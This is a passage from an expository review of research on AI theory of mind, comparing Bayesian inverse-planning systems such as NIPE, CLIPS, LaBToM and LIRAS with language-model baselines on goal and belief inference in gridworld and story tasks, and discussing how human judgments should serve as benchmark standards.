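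Many AI benchmarks instead have one official answer per question. To see how well such answers represent people, Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of ten benchmarks and had 240 participants answer with sliders from 1 to 100. On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, and fewer than half agreed with it on more than a quarter of the questions. In a revised version of the paper, which covers nine of the tasks, agreement ranged from 45% on judging whether a remark is supportive to 88% on simple ethical questions, and was 82% on BigToM, a test of theory of mind.

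In the first version, about 58% of the slider ratings fell between 20 and 80, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that people's judgments are graded. Sliders may encourage middling answers, so the exact share means little. But the gameshow gives a good reason to want graded answers. In the spatial example in the first table, Alice has taken one step south, which is on the way to both silver and bronze. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (β at 1 and an open grid), the probabilities are 73% for silver, 20% for bronze and 7% for gold. A model that was certain of silver would get full marks on a test with one correct answer, even though certainty after one step would be a mistake.

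Averages can also hide disagreement. Ying and colleagues use the example of The Dress, a photograph that some people see as one pair of colors and others as another. Nearly everyone is sure of what they see, yet the average suggests that everyone is unsure. They therefore want researchers to compare a model's whole spread of answers with the spread among people. The NIPE experiment met this standard only in part, because it collected graded ratings from people but compared each model with the average ratings. An average of 4 could mean that everyone was undecided or that half were sure of one trophy and half of another.

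People can be wrong, which is the obvious objection to using them as the standard. One benchmark question asks whether a riddle about jelly and jam is a joke. The punchline is that nobody can "jelly a clown" into a tiny car, but it's possible to jam one in. The official answer is yes, which Ying and colleagues list among the official answers that don't match human intuition. The riddle is plainly a joke, so the participants seem to be wrong here.

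Ying and colleagues accept that it is unclear which human errors a machine should share. They would not want it to copy racial prejudice, but a program that simulates buyers and sellers might need to reproduce people's tendency to fear losses more than they value gains. In the first version of the paper, they recommended that benchmarks supply both human ratings and unbiased answers where possible. In the revised version, they leave open which applications would benefit from human-like thinking.

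Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests made for people, such as intelligence and personality tests, and design tests specifically for AI. Ying and colleagues partly agree, warning that a model may pass a psychological test because its training prepared it for such tests. This is less of a concern for the gameshow because its scenes were new. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge research center CHIA, describes a *Science* article that also argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate or match a human.

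Alice is fictional, so there is no fact about which trophy she wanted. But the rules of the gameshow make some guesses much better than others, and people generally made the better ones. NIPE computes what a rational observer should conclude, so it matches people where they reason well. It would match them less well in scenes where they predictably make mistakes, but the paper reports no such scenes.

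Which standard matters more depends on the use. A robot that chooses its movements so that bystanders can tell what it is doing needs to predict what they will infer, including their mistakes. An assistant that fetches what someone wants needs to infer the person's actual goal, even when an onlooker would guess wrong. To test whether a model can do this, researchers need to know the players' true goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew them in their gem mazes, so they could compare a model's guesses with the true gem as well as with people's ratings.

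## Later models that add instructions, beliefs and images, 2023 to 2026

NIPE has GPT-3.5 turn sentences into code and then treats the code as correct. In the companion paper of June 2023, Ying and colleagues instead started from a possible plan and had GPT-3 score how likely a person with that plan would be to say a particular sentence. That score is a likelihood, so the program can use it directly in Bayes' rule. An ambiguous sentence then lends some support to several goals, and the program doesn't have to choose one reading.

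### Instructions as evidence

The setting is a gem maze with two players, a human and a robot helper. In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem but needs the robot to open a door to reach any of the others. The red gem is closer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to a blue one. The human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

For each gem, the program works out the best joint plan and keeps only the robot's actions that are worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. It gives GPT-3 those actions, along with seven examples of actions paired with requests. The program then calculates the probability of the whole request from the probabilities GPT-3 assigns to each successive word. Here the request fits the plans for yellow and blue but fits the plan for red badly. Under the plan for green, the human has no reason to ask for anything.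 The players' later moves are needed to tell yellow from blue.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the program ignored instructions that people had seen, the correlation fell to 0.87. Before anyone in the scene moved, people who had seen the instruction gave the true gem an average probability of 51%. Those who hadn't gave it 23%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four gems. The experiment had no LLM-only baseline. The method needs a list of plans to score the sentence against, and a person has to decide in advance which actions are worth mentioning.

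In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) turned this observer into an assistant called CLIPS. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that are still possible. If the human asks it to open a red door and there are two, CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems the human is likely to want. It counts the human's moves as evidence but not its own, because otherwise it could infer from its idleness that the human needed no help.

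In 30 maze problems, 97% of the keys and doors that CLIPS chose were the right ones, compared with 83% for the average of 100 participants and 39% for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images. GPT-4V was a weak comparison because it saw only the last frame of each animation and answered once. Cut-down versions of CLIPS are a more informative comparison: plans were 26% longer when the assistant used only the instruction and 68% longer when it used only the human's moves. CLIPS can't ask what the human meant, as a person often would.

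### Sentences about beliefs

In these mazes everyone can see where everything is. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hid the keys in boxes, so a player's moves depend on what the player believes the boxes contain. If the player walks past box 1 and opens box 3, an onlooker might say that the player thought the key must be in box 3. The paper's model, LaBToM, rates how well such sentences fit what the player did.

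A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first translates the sentence into a formal language of belief. Words about belief become thresholds on the probability that the player assigns to something:

| Word | Probability the player must assign |
|---|---|
| might | at least 20% |
| likely | at least 70% |
| believes | at least 75% |
| must | at least 95% |

In this language, someone "knows" something if they believe it and it is true. The inference program then lists every possible combination of goal, box contents and initial belief, of which there can be several thousand. It weights each combination by how well it explains the player's moves and checks whether the sentence is true in it. A sentence with no evidence for or against it scores 50%.

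Ying and colleagues had 42 people write sentences about players in 20 scenes, and another 198 people rate a selection of those sentences. They also measured the translation step separately, which they had not done for NIPE. Llama translated 91% of 125 sentences correctly. When the formal language had no words such as "believes" and "might", and Llama had to write the probability comparisons directly, it translated only 42% correctly. The two notations can express the same things, so the gain came from using the one whose structure is closer to English.

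The correlations with people's ratings were:

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, assuming the player doesn't plan ahead | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, assuming the player knows what is in the boxes | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

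With translations corrected by hand, LaBToM's correlation with people's ratings reached 0.81, so translation errors explain only a small part of the gap between its ratings and theirs. GPT-4o was given more information than the 2023 baselines. Its best prompt included an image, a written account of the moves, and people's ratings of the four other sentences about the same scene, but it still often gave high ratings to sentences that people thought unlikely. LaBToM also had an advantage, because Ying and colleagues fitted its thresholds to the ratings it was predicting. This advantage was small, since even the worst-fitting thresholds in the range they searched gave a correlation of 0.71.

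LaBToM did badly on sentences about what the player knew at the start, where the correlation was 0.31 even with corrected translations. If the player heads confidently for box 3 and turns out to be right about the key, LaBToM counts that as knowledge. People tend to deny that the player knew, apparently because the player had not yet looked inside. Many philosophers would also say that knowledge requires more than a true belief.

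The model is a partial answer to the question Baker and colleagues left open in 2017 about beliefs people express in language. But its formal language can only describe beliefs about facts of the maze, so it can't represent a belief about another person's mind, such as what Harold believes Julie wants him to think.

### LIRAS: writing the whole model from text and images

NIPE's direct successor appeared as a preprint in June 2025. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, called it LIRAS. NIPE's language model filled in the details of a world that people had largely built. In LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model that reads images as well as text, writes the description of the world and of the agent:

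1. From the written instructions, Gemini writes a complete PDDL domain, with the kinds of object, their properties and all the actions.
2. From the same text, it fills in the agent's settings. These include the possible goals, what each action might cost, whether the agent can see the whole map, and how noisy its choices are.
3. It looks at each image one square at a time and writes code for whatever is in the square. A program then works out the agent's actions from the changes between images.
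4. A fixed inference program, an extension of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, weighs the combinations of goals, preferences, costs and beliefs that the settings allow.

For the food-truck scenes, the settings have to record that the student sees only part of the campus and that buildings block the view. For the gem maze, the settings can leave out beliefs because the player sees everything. All the tests use the same set of prompts, which includes one worked example about a boy looking for balls and plates.

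The tests included 78 food-truck scenes and 47 scenes in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of ground and may pick up packages. In the astronaut scenes, the observer has to infer how tiring each kind of ground is and how much the astronaut values each package. The remaining scenes were gem mazes. For three of the maze variants, Ying and colleagues reused animations from the basic version and changed only the written rule about keys, so any difference in people's answers comes from the language. Twenty people rated each variant.

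They also ran a control that the NIPE experiment lacked. Gemini wrote the same code, then read it and answered the questions itself, without an inference program. The table compares both versions with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The last column shows how well the answers from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half, if the preprint reports this.

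| Question | LIRAS | LIRAS without inference program | o3 alone | Two halves of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | -0.08 | 0.80 | |
| Maze: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
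| Maze: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Maze: different-color rule | 0.74 | -0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Maze: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Removing the inference program lowered the correlation on every question, including a drop from 0.80 to 0.03 on food-truck beliefs. Gemini could write a usable model of the situation but couldn't reason from it to the answer. Because the code was the same in both versions, this comparison is much better evidence that the inference step helps than NIPE's lead over GPT-4. However, the result applies only to Gemini 2.0 Flash, as Ying and colleagues did not give the code to o3, which might have made better use of it.

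The comparison with o3 is closer. LIRAS was clearly ahead on both food-truck questions and on the value of the packages. On the other six questions the 95% intervals overlap, including reusable keys, where LIRAS scored 0.75 and o3 0.52. o3 had the higher score on three of those six, including the different-color rule, where its 0.79 was close to the 0.80 correlation between two halves of the participants. By 2025, a language model answering alone matched people on the kind of rule that GPT-4 had failed on two years earlier, although the scenes were different and used images.

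Ying and colleagues write in the abstract that LIRAS outperforms state-of-the-art models "across all domains", and they kept that wording in the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The preprint's figures don't support this claim for the two-player maze. Ying and colleagues are more accurate in the discussion section, where they write that LIRAS matches or beats such models on most tasks.

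One maze suggests why o3 had trouble with reusable keys. The player walks up a few steps and turns right, towards a distant blue key. When each key could be used only once, people thought gem B was the most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the nearer keys on the left. When keys were reusable, the distant key could open both blue doors on the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings shifted in the same way, but the other models still rated B highest.

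The appendix includes an explanation, apparently o3's, that describes fetching the key and opening both doors to reach gem A. It still gives A only 10 points out of 100 and B 60, because the route to A is longer. The model therefore seems to have interpreted the rule correctly but differed from people in how much it counted a long trip against a goal. NIPE's prior also favored nearer goals, whereas LIRAS gives every gem the same prior.

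The baselines had a fairer chance than in 2023. They received the same rules and images as LIRAS and reasoned step by step, and their results were averaged over three answers, while LIRAS gave only one. But they had to read whole images, while LIRAS looked at one square at a time because Ying and colleagues had found that current models read whole scenes unreliably. Some of o3's errors may therefore come from misreading the images. Misreading can't explain all of Gemini's errors, since it still failed when it was given the scene in code.

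The square-by-square method also confines LIRAS to grids. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that PDDL doesn't handle continuous movement, that LIRAS can't yet model competing agents well, and that their prompts may not work for new kinds of world. LIRAS needs every rule in writing, even those a human reader would assume, such as that people can't walk through buildings. Ying and colleagues also had to add a list of the possible actions to the instructions. Like NIPE, LIRAS keeps the first code that runs, even if it misstates a rule.

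### Other ways to divide the work

Other researchers leave more of the judgment to the language model and don't use a PDDL planner. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o propose 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimate how likely each move would be under each one, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis. In their test, the diner walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and turns back to a Chinese one, passing a Mexican one on the way. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this explanation an average probability of 48%, compared with 12% when GPT-4o worked through the same steps in one prompt and 1% when it answered directly. These figures come from ten runs on a single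 path, and the best explanation was chosen by the researchers, not derived from human ratings.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automated the choice of agent model. The program proposes which mental states matter in a problem, then uses a language model to do the Bayesian inference. Ying and colleagues tried to compare it with LIRAS, but AutoToM accepts only text, and neither Gemini nor GPT-4o could describe the mazes accurately enough for a fair comparison.

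These methods are more flexible because nobody has to write down a map or a set of rules. The drawback is that the likelihoods depend on a language model's estimate of how far out of the way a step is, which a planner would calculate.

In everyday life there may be nothing to calculate from, so a guess may be the only option. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied short stories about pairs of people. In one, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. What this reveals depends on what else they could have done, such as fetching a knife or walking away. A language model lists these alternatives and scores each on how well it satisfies the pair's desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A fixed inverse-planning model then infers what the pair wanted, or how close their relationship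 is.

The new part of that model is a cost for discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. With γ at 1, sharing a burrito is eight times as uncomfortable for a pair at 0.2 as for a pair at 0.9. Biting from the same burrito therefore suggests that two people are close, but less strongly if they were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. People's judgments followed this pattern in six experiments with 1,554 participants. The model's correlations with those judgments were about 0.99, while a version without the discomfort term could not infer closeness.

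Those correlations are not comparable with NIPE's 0.927. Chen and colleagues averaged over all the stories in each condition, which removes most of the differences between individual stories, and they fitted the model's weights to people's judgments. More importantly, weights fitted to the food stories predicted judgments about stories of sharing a bed or confiding a secret almost as well (0.977) as weights fitted to those stories (0.988).

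### Language models tested alone in 2026

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) also tested four newer language models on goal inference, without any of this machinery. They gave each model the PDDL code for a planning puzzle, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions. The puzzles came from four standard domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck, and had about 14 possible goals on average. The study did not use NIPE's gameshow scenes, and it scored answers against the agent's true goal, not human ratings.

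For comparison, they ran a conventional program that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many the agent has taken. The table shows how often the true goal was among those each method rated most likely:

| Method | 10% of actions shown | 50% shown | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting required steps | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
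| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

The first column overstates how well the language models did, because a method could give several tied goals as its answer. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS gave nearly five goals on average, while the conventional program gave 1.3. Qwen's scores are low partly because it often returned no usable answer.

GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, surprisingly beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when Gusmão and colleagues ran the test. The likely reason is that GPT-OSS reasoned more. The prompt required scores first and an explanation afterwards, as in the printed GPT-4 example from the NIPE experiment. But GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, far more than the answer needed, so it must have done most of its reasoning before giving any scores. GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200,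 so its results probably understate what it could do with more time to reason. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

When every action is shown, GPT-5.4's errors also have little to do with inferring intentions, because the agent has already reached its goal and a model only has to carry out the actions in order and check which goal is true at the end. GPT-5.4 scored 96% on truck deliveries but only 54% on a dockyard puzzle with plans of about 52 actions. In one block-stacking problem, it had the complete list of moves but still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong. In NIPE and LIRAS, a planning program keeps track of the state of the world, so a long plan does not cause this kind of mistake.
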